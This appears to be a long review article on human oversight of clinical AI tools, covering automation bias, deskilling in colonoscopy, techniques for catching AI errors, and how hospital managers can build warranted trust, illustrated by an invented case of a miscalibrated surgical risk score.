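Researchers found the same problem in radiology before language models were common. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

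| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI was simulated, and the researchers chose its error rate of 12 in 40, so the experiment shows how strongly a trusted suggestion can influence readers, but not how often wrong suggestions mislead readers in a clinic.

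Wrong advice from an AI may mislead people partly for reasons unrelated to its source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. A second human opinion can therefore also mislead a reviewer who hears it before forming a view.

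*Black Box Warning* cites a study from ordinary care in which automated readings of heart tracings wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% they gave unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent blood clots.

### The missing study of surgeons

None of these experiments tested surgeons during an operation. Agler's FDA slides describe automation bias as "well-documented across healthcare AI", which is fair for image reading and written cases but an extrapolation for the operating room. The closest experiment with advice given during a task may be *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, in which doctors received spoken suggestions from an AI while they questioned a simulated patient. That experiment also found signs of over-reliance.

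Surgeons might be better than radiologists at catching the AI's errors because they have evidence that the software did not supply. They can move the tissue, touch a landmark or turn the overlay off. They might also be worse at it, because they have less time and their hands are busy. Taking over from a robot mid-operation is also difficult, and no test with written cases can reproduce that difficulty.

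A surgical department could get a rough answer from its own recordings. Twenty surgeons could each watch ten clips of gallbladder removal with coloured "no-go" zones, with the zones wrong in three of the clips, and mark where they would cut. That gives 60 encounters with a wrong zone, enough for a usable estimate for the department but not for any one surgeon. Half of the surgeons could watch the clips without the zones, which would show how many of the bad cuts the software had caused. The test would overestimate how often surgeons catch errors during operations, when they also have to control bleeding.

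### Whether clinicians lose the skill to check

Reviewers can catch errors only if they know what the right answer looks like. If regular work with AI wears that skill away (deskilling), oversight weakens even if the software stays the same. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

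Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. The software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those on AI-free days in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5).

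That is a loss of about a fifth, among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study looked back at records and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for American gastroenterologists, raises several objections:

- The paper does not make clear whether chance alone decided which of the later patients had an examination without AI.
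- The two groups of patients differed, for example in the proportion of women. The researchers adjusted for this, but other differences may remain.
- They did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.
- The overall detection rate was low, at 25.7%, while the American target is 35%. The result may not apply to doctors who find more.

The doctors found as many of the more dangerous growths, called advanced adenomas, per examination after the change as before it. They also found eight cancers, compared with six before. These numbers are too small to be reassuring, but they fit the possibility that the doctors mostly missed small growths.

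A later study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Experienced doctors' rate stayed about the same, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's rate after AI differed from its starting rate by more than chance could explain.

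The two results are less contradictory than they look. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days of the same weeks, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. The Norwegian study is also too small to rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, its figures are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning over two years could have hidden a loss, and some did very few examinations in the last phase.

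Deskilling is therefore a serious possibility, but nobody has established that it happens. There is even less evidence for surgery and drug safety, so it makes sense for departments in those fields to measure how well their staff perform unaided before introducing an AI tool. Without that baseline, they won't be able to tell whether their staff have got worse.

### What helps people catch errors

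#### Deciding first

According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, people over-rely on AI less when they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Some over-reliance remains, however. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had all written down their own answers, but they still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which the tool wrongly contradicted it.

The order of opinions may also matter less for overall accuracy than for catching errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors who used the AI did better than doctors with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

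Deciding before seeing the AI's answer takes time, so it suits rare, serious decisions, as when a surgeon sketches a route before opening the software's plan. A safety officer who did this for every coded term would be doing the whole job by hand, but could do it for reports of deaths and for a small random sample. The sample would also supply the paired answers needed to measure reliance.

#### Showing uncertainty

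A signal that an output may be wrong shows reviewers where to focus. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

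The trial cannot show which of the two signals helped. Its errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to spot because the researchers planted them. A language model's own mistakes often arise because the case is hard or the published evidence is misleading, and other models may make the same mistake. The light would then be green for a wrong answer, which might be worse than having no light.

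Software can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians from nine US states made treatment decisions about patients with acute respiratory failure. Wrong predictions made their decisions less accurate than when they worked alone, and withholding those predictions recovered part of the loss. But clinicians left more patients untreated who needed treatment when the software withheld its prediction. This happened only among clinicians new to AI, who may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient was safe. A tool that withholds a prediction should indicate that it has none, and staff need to learn that this does not mean the patient is safe.

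#### Explanations

Explanations have a poor record of helping clinicians catch AI errors. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy to 61.7%. Accuracy was 63.9% when each prediction came with an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

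Explanations can make a wrong answer harder to reject. When physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study thought that none of the cited sources supported the tool's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance alone. In the second set of cases, the physicians had read the citations and judged them to be good.

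*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares several explanation formats in radiology. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, while a list of possible diagnoses, the format doctors know best, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

*Trusting the Tool* cites a finding that helps explain this mixed record. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A safety officer can quickly check the word "recovered" if clicking on it shows the line of the doctor's letter it came from. A link to a 40-page guideline mostly makes the output seem more authoritative. In surgery, the equivalent quick check is touching a known landmark with the probe, which takes seconds and does not depend on the software's own explanation.

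#### Planted cases and practice without AI

Planted errors are the best way to measure oversight. They may also improve it, but none of these trials tested whether reviewers who regularly see planted errors later catch more real ones. They probably help if reviewers learn immediately about each one they miss. An annual score is unlikely to change how reviewers read the next report.

Regular work without AI, the usual suggestion for preventing deskilling, may not be enough. The doctors in the Polish study already had AI-free days, and they found less on those days. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". Unaided sessions are still worth having because they keep people able to work when the software fails and let the department measure how well doctors perform without AI. They are more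 likely to preserve skill if someone checks the results and discusses the misses, which may otherwise go unnoticed.

### When a human check makes things worse

If reviewers catch few of the AI's errors and reject many of its right answers, it may be better to remove the reviewers. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that this will soon be true of much medical thinking, such as diagnosis and the choice of treatment. They expect that human corrections will usually make the AI less accurate.

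The Medical Economics essay *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) relies on two reviews. One pooled 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, and found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better at the task but worsened them when the AI was better. The other covered 52 clinical studies and found that doctors with AI did no better than the AI alone.

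Individual trials show the same pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The clinicians in the worked example also lowered accuracy, from 90% to 83%.

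The American Medical Association's policy is still to keep physicians in the loop, as its chief executive told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), but this does not answer the evidence. Better objections concern what the studies measured. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji points out that most of them score steps such as choosing a test or naming a diagnosis, often with simulated patients, and that doing these steps better does not always make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

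Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that AI often beats doctors when someone gives it the relevant facts, but he doubts that it will replace the other things doctors do for patients. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler, who point to a study of 461 real visits. In that study the AI questioned the patients itself, and its treatment recommendations were better than those of the doctors, who had access to the AI's recommendations. The study answers the objection about hand-picked facts but not Ranji's, because it compared recommendations rather than patients' outcomes, and doctors with access to a recommendation may not have read it.

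Two of the essay's authors also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in that company and in OpenAI. The essay lists surgery among the physical tasks that current robots cannot do alone.

Average accuracy is not enough to decide whether to keep a human check, because it treats all errors as equal. In the worked example, the clinicians caught 10 errors and introduced 45. The check still does more good than harm if the caught errors would have been, on average, more than 4.5 times as harmful as the introduced ones. That is easily true if the caught errors are drugs that would have killed the patient and the introduced ones are needless blood tests, but not if all the errors are of the same kind. A department therefore needs to know which errors its reviewers catch, as well as how many.

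Another option is to keep the reviewers but change their power. If the clinicians in the example could not replace an output they disagreed with, but could send it to a second expert who had seen neither answer, they would refer 55 cases. The result would beat the tool alone if the second expert were right in more than 45 of those 55, or 82%. That may be hard for one expert on disputed cases, but it is much easier than making the first reviewers right about all 500.

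A department can remove the check if a local test shows that its reviewers make the results worse, provided the errors are mild, reversible or exposed by a later step. Staff still have to sample the outputs, or nobody will notice when the tool's accuracy falls below that of the people it replaced. If the reviewers of irreversible decisions fail the test, the tool should not act on their approval until the hospital or company finds a check that works.

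## What managers do to sustain clinicians' trust

Surgeons who use a risk score have seldom tested it themselves. They rely on the hospital to have tested it, on managers to announce changes, and on colleagues to mention errors. Their trust in an algorithm is therefore partly trust in the organisation that introduced it. They may not use a good tool if their department is badly run, and they may defer too much to a poor one because the hospital has endorsed it.

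Managers should aim for warranted trust rather than maximum use. Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable the tool is for the particular task, site and patients. If a tool predicts complications well for planned operations but badly for emergencies, staff should ignore it in emergencies, so a 60% usage rate may be a good result.

### Where clinicians' trust comes from

Clinicians often say they trust a tool because of the institution behind it. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, doctors attributed their trust in an X-ray sorting programme to their confidence in the institution. One said the programme seemed more credible because the whole institution supported it, and assumed that the institution had added safeguards. *From resistance to reliance* found that a radiologist may personally trust a tool but not use it until the hospital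 has formally validated it, and that colleagues' opinions and the developer's reputation also shape trust. In *Is accuracy enough?* (Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues, 2026), patients and clinicians in Norway reported high trust in institutions and low trust in commercial AI companies.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* seems at first to contradict this. Of the 1,692 US physicians surveyed in January and February, 88% said it was important in helping them adopt an AI tool that a trusted body had validated its safety and efficacy and kept monitoring it. Only 48% said the same about a recommendation from leaders in their practice or specialty, and 44% about other physicians using the tool.

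The results are consistent if doctors value an institution's support mainly as a sign that someone has tested the tool. The doctor in the X-ray study said almost exactly that. If so, a manager who endorses an untested tool uses up trust earned by earlier, more careful decisions. The survey records only what doctors say about themselves, and they may underestimate how much their colleagues influence them.

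The survey's figures on use are less relevant to surgery. Of the physicians surveyed, 81% were aware of AI in their practice or used it, and 72% used at least one tool. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%), and 17% used AI to help with diagnosis.

People in different jobs also need different reasons to trust AI. In *Aligning trust across the healthcare workforce*, a May 2026 post on the blog of the journal *BMJ Leader*, the British GP and healthcare executive Karen Wallace describes a study of 218 clinicians, operational staff and leaders at one independent healthcare provider. Clinicians wanted to be able to defend an AI-supported decision if someone challenged it. Operational staff wanted to know who owned each step and whom to call when something went wrong. Leaders wanted visible governance and assurance from regulators.

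These differences come from what people wrote or said. On the numerical questions, the groups differed only modestly, and more than 60% of respondents in every group answered "Maybe" when asked whether the organisation was ready for AI. The study covered only one provider's staff, who can't represent a whole health service. Still, it suggests that managers could easily make the mistake of circulating an approved policy because it reassures them, when surgeons need to know what they could say to a patient's lawyer.

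Trust also falls as patients get sicker. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. They found that 75% would trust AI recommendations for stable patients, but 44% would for critically ill ones. The questions were hypothetical, and many of the clinicians had never used AI at work. Darla and colleagues suggest introducing AI first where patients are stable. That is sensible even if it doesn't make staff more comfortable with the tool, because errors there do less harm.

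### What people do after seeing an algorithm err

The five best-known experiments on losing trust in algorithms, reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), tested nearly 2,400 students and online volunteers rather than clinicians. Participants predicted either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and a statistical model made the same predictions. Before choosing whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus, some participants saw how the model had performed, some saw how the person had performed, some saw both and some saw neither.

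The model did better than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task and nearly twice as large in the airline task. Yet volunteers who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, because they had seen its mistakes. Those who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to choose the model, though 83% of them had seen it do better.

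Seeing the model make mistakes lowered volunteers' confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing a person make larger mistakes lowered confidence in that person in only one of the four. Volunteers were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves, which suggests that people resist an algorithm more when it would replace their own judgement.

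Part of the problem was unrealistic expectations. Volunteers who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six right.

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that consumers also avoided algorithmic advice because they assumed that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from mistakes. Telling them that the algorithm could learn reduced this avoidance.

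These results may not carry over fully to clinicians, who have a patient's life at stake rather than a small bonus. However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes similar behaviour. In some cases, clinicians' trust collapsed after an error even though the tool was performing as well as expected. The review also describes clinicians accepting wrong recommendations.

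Clinicians can tell good AI advice from bad to some extent. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 professionals, mostly nurses, each reviewed 21 written cases and trusted the AI less when its recommendation was wrong. A drop in trust is therefore sometimes justified, and a manager should find out whether it is before trying to reverse it.

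Good oversight can lower clinicians' trust in AI. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, software checked whether pharmacists had filled a prescription with the right pill. When it rejected a correct pill, trust fell more if pharmacists saw its advice after making their own decision than if they saw it before. A department that asks staff to decide before they see the AI's answer should expect them to catch more of its mistakes and trust it less.

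### Why a little control changes so much

People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) told volunteers that a model's predictions of students' test scores were off by an average of 17.5 percentile points. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. Volunteers who had some control also made more accurate forecasts, because more of them used the model.

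People were more likely to choose the model if they could adjust it, but how much they could adjust it made little difference. In a second experiment, 47% chose the model when they could not change it, 71% when they could adjust it by up to 10 points, and 68% when they could adjust it by only 2. In a third, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied and more willing to use an algorithm again.

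This finding is useful to managers but easy to abuse. If a hospital added a slider that barely changes a risk score, surgeons would probably accept the score more often. They would feel in control without being able to stop a dangerous recommendation. The AIM-NASH rules also limit what pathologists can change, but openly and for a stated reason.

Limiting how much people can adjust an AI's output makes sense when their changes tend to add errors and no single change matters much. But when a decision could injure a patient, the clinician needs to be able to reject the output completely.

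### Six tasks, in order

No trial has shown that any of these tasks improves care. They are based on the research above and on reports from clinicians and hospital leaders.

#### Choose the problem with clinicians

Clinicians should help decide which problem needs solving before anyone sees a product. In the American Medical Association's survey, 55% of physicians wanted managers to consult them on adopting AI and another 30% wanted to be responsible for it. In Wallace's study, more than 90% agreed that staff in all roles should have a meaningful voice, but many doubted that this happened.

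In TechTarget's *How health systems are building clinician trust in AI*, Adam Wright, who directs the clinical informatics centre at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, says hospitals often make the mistake of getting excited about a model and then looking for a problem to use it on. His team has done better by starting with quality, safety and workflow problems. In a surgical department, a meeting could begin with last year's complications and ask which ones staff could have prevented with earlier warning. Staff may find that the problem was a shortage of intensive care beds, in which case the department doesn't need a prediction.

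Clinicians who join only after the hospital has signed the contract will know that their opinion changes nothing.

#### State what the tool cannot do

Before a tool's release, managers should give staff one page describing which patients and data it cannot handle and how often it will be wrong. Telling staff that "about two in every 100 patients rated low-risk will still have a complication" prepares them for the first error better than telling them the tool is "98% accurate", although both may describe the same tool.

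A department that states a tool's limits honestly may see less use in the first month than one that oversells it. Most volunteers who knew about the 17.5-point error rejected the model when they could not adjust it. However, high expectations can quickly lead to disappointment. For example, the volunteers who expected 30 exact rankings would have seen six.

#### Publish local results

A senior cardiologist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* would not fully trust AI until it had proved itself "in our patients and in our hospital". A hospital can provide that proof with its own silent run, but not with a vendor's study.

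Each month, the department should publish how many alarms were true, how many complications the tool missed, how often clinicians overruled it, and who turned out to be right in those cases. It should include the bad months, since staff will soon distrust a dashboard that shows only good news. Small departments should give counts as well as percentages, so that nobody mistakes two errors in ten cases for a trend.

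#### Give paid time for checking

A hospital that expects clinicians to check an AI tool's output has to schedule time for it. Suppose a tool drafts surgical risk assessments for 300 patients a month and saves ten minutes on each, or 50 hours in total. If a proper check takes five minutes, the net saving is 25 hours. A manager who fills all 50 hours with extra clinics leaves no time for checking, even if hospital policy requires it.

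Training needs paid time too. In the association's survey, 27% of physicians had received no AI training, and only 11% of those with some training said they had received "a lot". The most popular format was training as part of learning the electronic health record, followed by learning on the job, and the least popular was training by AI companies.

#### Answer reported errors by a deadline

Physicians in the survey also named a designated channel for raising problems among their main requirements, but such a channel is useful only if someone responds to the reports. Psychiatric nurses interviewed for *Perceptions and Enhancement Needs of Psychiatric Nurses on Patient Safety Competency* said that reporting an incident led to paperwork, blame or no acknowledgement, so staff kept less serious incidents to themselves. The study was not about AI, but nothing suggests that people would report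 software errors more willingly.

A workable rule is to acknowledge a clinician's concern within one working day and answer it within ten. The team should explain what it found and what will change, or why nothing will. The department can publish the number of overdue answers beside the tool's accuracy. Vanderbilt runs surveys and feedback sessions, and when a user does not understand a suggestion, the team explains it and tries to make the system more accurate or clearer.

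#### Protect those who overrule the tool

Clinicians need to know what will happen to them if they reject AI advice that turns out to be right. According to *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward*, a hospital in Shenzhen has adopted a severe policy under which clinicians who override a correct AI recommendation are liable for any resulting harm. Developers are liable for proven design flaws, and clinicians keep ultimate responsibility for the final decision.

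Under the Shenzhen rule, clinicians are judged by information that nobody has when they decide. A doctor who doubts a recommendation will think first about the consequences of being wrong alone, and accepting it will often feel safer. The rule therefore discourages the disagreement that human oversight depends on.

A better policy is to judge whether a decision was reasonable given what the clinician knew, regardless of whether they followed the tool or overruled it. A short note of the reason should be enough to protect someone who overruled it. This also gives clinicians the defensible decision they asked for in Wallace's study. The department can still measure how often its staff, as a group, reject good advice.

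### One wrong score and three responses

In this invented case, a hospital uses software before bowel surgery to estimate each patient's risk of a serious complication. High-risk patients go to intensive care afterwards and the rest go to an ordinary ward. Where patients recover affects how quickly staff treat a complication, but not whether it happens. In five months the software has rated 400 patients low-risk and 100 high-risk, and surgeons have used its score for 80% of patients.

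In week 1, a man whom the software rated low-risk develops a severe infection on the ward. A nurse notices it overnight, and he recovers in intensive care. By morning every operating room has heard about the case, but management says nothing about it. By week 3, surgeons are using the software's risk score for only 30% of patients.

The hospital's switch-off rule would have required suspending the tool if the man had been seriously harmed. He was not, so the manager has to choose whether to defend the tool, withdraw it, or pause it and report back.

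The manager has good figures for defending the software. The hospital had told surgeons that about 2% of low-risk patients would have a complication, or eight in 400. Nine did, and chance alone would produce nine or more about 40% of the time. The software also flagged 16 of the 25 patients who had complications, while old records suggest that surgeons alone would have flagged about 12. If so, surgeons' reduced use of the software means that about five patients a year with complications will be in the wrong bed.

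The 2015 experiments support a manager who defends a tool by its average performance, because people who abandon a better forecaster do worse. They also suggest that this defence won't persuade people, since the volunteers saw the comparison and still turned away from the model. Even a tool that performs better on average can fail one kind of patient.

Withdrawing the tool is the right choice if it fails the conditions the hospital set before release, or if nobody can explain an error that might kill the next patient. Withdrawal is quick and shows staff that safety matters more than the purchase. But a single error is weak evidence, and no hospital dismisses a surgeon for one missed complication. Here, the hospital would lose software that flagged four extra patients in five months. Staff who like a tool may also stop reporting its errors if they think one report will get it withdrawn.

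The manager returns the software to a silent run for two weeks and writes to every user the same day to explain what happened, what the team is checking and when it will report back. The pause affects about 45 patients. Based on the figures above, fewer than one of them will probably miss an earlier place in intensive care.

The review finds that the man was taking steroids, which raise the risk of infection. The software could not read his drug list because it existed only as a scanned letter. The team then checks all 400 low-risk patients.

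| Patients rated low-risk | Number | Complications | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug list in the electronic record | 375 | 5 | 1.3% |
| Drug list only in a scanned letter | 25 | 4 | 16% |
| All | 400 | 9 | 2.3% |

The second row includes the man whose case prompted the review, which exaggerates the problem. Without him, three of 24 patients had complications, compared with about half a case expected from the 2% estimate. If that estimate were correct, this would happen by chance about 1% of the time. The software was as accurate as promised overall, but surgeons were right to doubt it for some patients.

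In week 5 the software returns with two changes. It shows "not scored" for any patient whose drug list is a scanned document, with a reminder that this does not mean low-risk. Surgeons can send any patient to intensive care without giving a reason, but they need a colleague's agreement to move a high-risk patient to the ward. The manager sends everyone the table, the cause and a list of other data that the software cannot read.

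Several findings indirectly support this response. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* argues that an explanation after an error should describe the system's limits instead of acknowledging the error in general terms. The experiments on adjustable forecasts suggest that some surgeons will return to the system once they can adjust its output. Reich and colleagues' work suggests that showing that something has improved also helps.

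The manager has to be accurate about what improved. Most cleared software does not learn on its own, so it would usually be false to tell clinicians that "the AI has learned from this case" when the hospital learned from it and people changed the software.

If use recovers to 65% by week 12, the manager would do better to compare the surgeons who use the score with those who don't, and see whose patients end up in the right beds, than to try to recover the missing 15 points. If the surgeons who ignore the score do equally well, there is no reason to press them to use it.

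The manager's worst decision was to say nothing for two weeks. A message on the first morning might have kept more surgeons using the score, and it would have warned them about the scanned letters sooner.

### How managers lose trust

Setting a target for how often clinicians accept a tool's recommendations discourages them from checking those recommendations. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time and managers want clinicians to accept 95% of its outputs. Out of 500 recommendations, clinicians must accept 475, so even if they accept all 450 correct ones, they must also accept 25 of the 50 wrong ones. Clinicians who reject more than 25 wrong recommendations will miss the target. Managers who want a numerical target should set one for the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

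Alerts that mention rising acceptance of AI put pressure on clinicians, though less than a target does. At Emory, 8 of 11 interviewees preferred an alert that did not openly mention it. Telling a doctor how many colleagues agree with the software gives no information about the patient.

Staff cuts do more lasting damage when managers make them on the assumption that the tool works. If a drug company shrinks its safety department because software now sorts its side-effect reports, nobody may be left to read a whole batch when the software's error rate jumps. Staff will see this risk before their manager does. They will also notice that their corrections help justify the next cut, which gives them good reason to stop correcting the software.

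Susan Grant, a nurse executive, calls fear of replacement one of the biggest sources of resistance to AI. In *Clinician trust in AI is not a one-time milestone*, Grant (2026) advises leaders to keep telling staff that AI supports their role without diminishing it. This helps only if it is true, so a manager who plans to cut posts should say so, and wait to cut them until the tool has run long enough to show how much human work is left.

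When managers say nothing after an incident, staff have to explain it for themselves. In the case above, surgeons reasonably concluded that the score was unreliable for all patients, because nobody had told them otherwise. Even if lawyers advise a hospital not to discuss an injury, the manager can still tell staff that the tool is under review, which patients it should not be used for in the meantime, and when to expect more information.

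### Is trust a proper goal for a manager?

Managers have a stake in whether staff use a tool, because they chose it, paid for it and may have promised savings to the board. Much of the advice they receive assumes that wider use is desirable. The consultancy KPMG offers to help healthcare organisations "turn trust into adoption, and adoption into better care". The World Economic Forum states in the subtitle of *The trust gap* (2025) that healthcare AI must "feel safe, not just be built safe". Sceptical clinicians can fairly ask whether a trust programme is meant to improve the tool or to wear down their objections.

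Hospitals also have a legal reason to want clinicians visibly involved. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, found that people held a hospital more responsible for an injury, and were more likely to say they would complain or sue, when AI was involved than when only a doctor was. Cambridge Judge Business School, where Kim works, reports that people blamed the hospital less when the doctor combined the AI's input with an independent assessment than when the doctor had a smaller role. The research suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process.

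That is good advice if a hospital's doctors do make independent assessments. If they have thirty seconds to approve each output, the same presentation misleads patients and uses the doctor as a shield against blame. The study measured how members of the public responded to descriptions of events, so it does not show which arrangement is safer.

One answer to the conflict of interest comes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who has long argued that institutions should aim to be trustworthy rather than to win more trust, since trust in the untrustworthy does harm. They should be competent, honest and reliable, and give people the evidence to judge whether they are. Trust in clinical software likewise has value only when the software is reliable, according to *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, a systematic review.

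This rightly has managers test a tool and report the results honestly before they try to persuade clinicians to use it. Persuasion is still needed, because the volunteers in the 2015 experiments abandoned a model they should have trusted more, and patients can suffer when clinicians do the same. Once a tool has worked well in local testing, a manager can legitimately encourage clinicians to use it by giving them some control over it and answering their doubts.

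The manager usually decides whether the tool has succeeded, which creates a conflict of interest. A hospital can reduce this conflict by having someone with no stake in the purchase, such as a patient-safety lead, publish the results and answer error reports. The manager's own performance review should count the wrong outputs that staff accepted and the correct ones they rejected, not total use. Clinicians can then check whether the hospital publishes unfavorable results about its own tool.
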